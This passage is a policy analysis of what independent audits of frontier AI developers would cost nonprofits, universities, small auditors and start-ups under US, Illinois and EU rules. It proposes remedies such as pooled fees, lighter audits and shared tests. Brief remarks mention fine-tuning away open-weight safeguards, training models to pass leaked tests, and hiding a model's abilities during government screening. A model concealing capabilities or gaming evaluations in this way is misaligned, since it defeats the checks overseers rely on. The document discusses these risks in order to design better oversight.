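Most nonprofit developers fall far below the American computing threshold. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a Seattle nonprofit, publishes its models' weights, training data and code. Its Olmo 3 model, released in November 2025, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 6 trillion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so Olmo 3 needed about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly more than 1% of the threshold.

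Apertus, a model from two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center, came closer. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is 6% of the American threshold but 63% of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Publishing a model's weights exempts it from some duties under the EU's AI Act, but not if it poses systemic risk. A somewhat larger successor could therefore face those duties if its developers offered it in the EU.

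If a university trained a model above 10²⁶ operations, the revenue test in Illinois wouldn't necessarily exempt it. A big research university takes in well over $500 million a year from tuition, grants and often hospitals, and the act counts revenue from outside AI. The federal bill's test of $1 billion in AI spending would exempt nearly every university. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 directly exempted accredited colleges and universities doing academic research.

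A university could still have duties under the FRONTIER Act even if it never trained a model from scratch. The U.S. House text counts the computing power used in a model's original training plus any used later to fine-tune it, or adapt it to new uses. A laboratory that fine-tuned a company's very large open-weight model might therefore count as a frontier developer. It wouldn't need an audit, but it would have to publish a report before releasing the model and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million a day, so Congress should make clear whether the bill covers such laboratories.

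A nonprofit would have more trouble paying for an audit than a company with the same budget. Ai2, for example, is a nonprofit that gives its models away, so it can't raise prices to cover the fee. Nonprofits normally pay no income tax, so they also can't recover part of the fee through a tax deduction. Grants usually come with a specified purpose, so a nonprofit may not be able to spend them on an audit.

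In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised an Ai2-led project $152 million over five years, or about $30 million a year. A $5 million audit would take 16% of a year's funding. An AAL-1 audit would take a much more realistic 1% to 2%.

Funders could include the cost of the audit in the grant. American accounting rules offer a precedent. A nonprofit that spends at least $1 million of federal money in a year must have an audit, and can charge the grants for a proportionate share of the cost. But a funder with a fixed budget would then support less research. A funder that also makes or sells AI, as Nvidia does, shouldn't choose the auditor.

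Open weights make some audit work cheaper. Outsiders can test the finished model without the developer's permission, and the developer has no customer traffic to monitor. Other work gets more expensive because anyone can fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights after release. A serious auditor would therefore have to try removing the safeguards this way before the release.

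Nonprofit control doesn't by itself justify relief from audit fees. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit foundation kept control of the company and held about 26% of its shares. The company has customers and investors, and can pay for an audit as easily as a rival without a foundation. With that stake, the foundation would bear roughly $1.3 million of a $5 million fee before tax. This would eventually leave it slightly less to give away, but it would be odd to exempt one of the world's largest AI developers for that reason.

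### Small audit firms

Auditors also have fixed costs. To get an IVO license under the FRONTIER Act, a firm would have to submit a plan covering its tests and methods, how it would keep them current, how it would get developers to correct problems, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. It would also need secure equipment and probably insurance. If all this cost $1 million a year, a firm with two clients would have to recover $500,000 from each, while a firm with ten would need only $100,000 from each.

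Insurance could be the hardest thing for a small auditor to buy. Professional liability policies increasingly exclude AI, which might leave the firm without cover for its main business. The bill's immunity for IVOs would reduce this problem for licensed firms, but a small firm that did only compliance audits would remain exposed to lawsuits.

Specialists could avoid some of the burden by working as subcontractors. The lead IVO would remain responsible for the whole assessment, so an organization that knows only about biological risks wouldn't need its own license. But it would still have to meet the same rules on qualifications, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. A small nonprofit that accepted a research grant from a fund backed by developers might fail the conflict-of-interest rules, depending on how officials wrote them.

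Sarbanes-Oxley made accounting firms register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board and undergo its inspections. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox reported in 2011 that more than 600 small audit firms then left the market for listed companies. The firms that left were generally of lower quality than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors.

Tougher entry requirements can improve a profession, but they might have a worse effect in AI, where some of the best evaluators have only a few dozen staff. Regulators could reduce this risk by licensing firms for a single type of test, or by providing a secure facility that several firms could share. Shared facilities would save money, but an attacker who broke into one could steal several developers' secrets.

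### Ways to reduce the burden

Desai, who runs a firm that would profit from a larger market, warns that smaller developers will go unexamined if assurance costs too much for them. Each of the usual remedies either shifts the cost to someone else or weakens part of the audit.

A size threshold is the easiest option to administer, but it imposes the full cost of an audit on a firm that barely crosses it. Under the federal bill, a start-up with $1.2 billion in AI spending and $49 million in revenue over 36 months needs no audit. If it sold another $2 million of services, it would have to hire an auditor within 90 days or by one year after the bill's enactment, whichever was later. The yearly cost could exceed those extra sales. The start-up might reasonably delay a product to stay exempt while continuing to train models, and the delay would not make anyone safer.

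Dropping the revenue test would remove this incentive. Even a $5 million yearly audit would cost a developer at the threshold only 1.5% of its AI spending, which seems bearable. A new developer could also start with a cheap audit and move to a deeper one after two years. But its safety practices may be weakest in those early years, so the first audit should at least check model security and who can approve a release.

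A fee scaled to revenue reflects what each developer can afford, but it doesn't cover the full cost of auditing smaller ones. If every developer paid 0.1% of its revenue for a $2.3 million audit, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay $500,000. An auditor that had to cover the other $1.8 million would avoid small clients, so the rule works only if a pooled fund or the government pays the difference.

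The Food and Drug Administration can waive the application fee for a company's first drug if the company and its affiliates have fewer than 500 employees in total, and larger companies make up the difference. Headcount would be a poor test for AI, because a company with 100 employees can spend billions of dollars on chips. A waiver based on total AI spending would be harder to exploit.

Government grants would spread the cost over taxpayers, but a developer that pays only a small share of the bill has less reason to control the price. With a grant for 80% of a $2.3 million audit, it would pay $460,000 and save only 20 cents for each dollar it cut from the bill. With a fixed grant of $1.8 million, it would pay about the same amount but keep the whole saving.

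A lighter audit reduces the total cost instead of shifting it to another payer. The auditor could examine a small developer's security and its models' most dangerous capabilities every year, and its governance every third year. This would cut the routine work, but a developer that knew the schedule could neglect governance between reviews. Random visits would reduce that risk, and the auditor could also return after a major incident.

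Small developers could also share tests. Desai describes a new offering that combines a SOC 2 security examination with certification of AI agents, so a company doesn't have to arrange the two separately. Shared tests for dangerous capabilities could save more, because few experts can write them. But if every auditor used the same tests, they would all miss the same problems, and a leak would let any developer train its model to pass. Each auditor should therefore keep some tests private, so sharing can't eliminate the fixed cost.

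A developer that operates in several places could save money if they all accepted the same audit. Suppose 60% of the work in a $2.3 million audit is the same in Illinois, the EU and a third jurisdiction. Three separate audits would cost $6.9 million, while doing the common part once would cut the total to about $4.1 million.

Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States already use the results of a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system. One careless auditor can therefore mislead all five governments. If governments shared audits of AI developers in the same way, developers might also look for the participating country that approves the least demanding auditors, so each government would need the right to reject an audit and repeat the work.

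### Small developers with dangerous models

The main objection to exempting small developers is that their models can still be dangerous, because a model's danger depends on what it can do. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte describes the FRONTIER Act as both risk-based and tiered by developer size. Risk and size overlap at present because the most capable models mostly come from very rich companies, but that could change.

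Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer would need only an eighth as many operations to match a model trained with 10²⁶. A fixed threshold would then miss models as capable as those that once seemed dangerous enough to require an audit. Officials should therefore be able to lower the threshold, though better safeguards may justify raising it in some cases.

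A final training run can already cost about as much as an audit. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the cost of the final run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research or the purchase of chips. A $5 million audit would have nearly doubled that. A later model trained on a similar budget might be dangerous, even if V3 wasn't.

Specialized models are a particular problem. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a California research nonprofit, released the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA that can write new genetic sequences. To make misuse harder, its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. By the usual rule of thumb, training Evo 2 took about 2% of the computing power needed to reach the American threshold. It probably also falls outside the laws because it isn't a general-purpose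 model. An outside check on whether leaving out those genomes worked would be valuable and cost much less than auditing a whole company.

The government would do better to screen models for a few severe dangers, whatever the developer's size. A failed test could trigger a narrow audit, and public money could cover whatever a small developer couldn't afford. Developers might try to hide a model's abilities during screening, so the government would have to write and run the tests itself. It would also need to see open-weight models before release, while the developer can still decide not to publish them.
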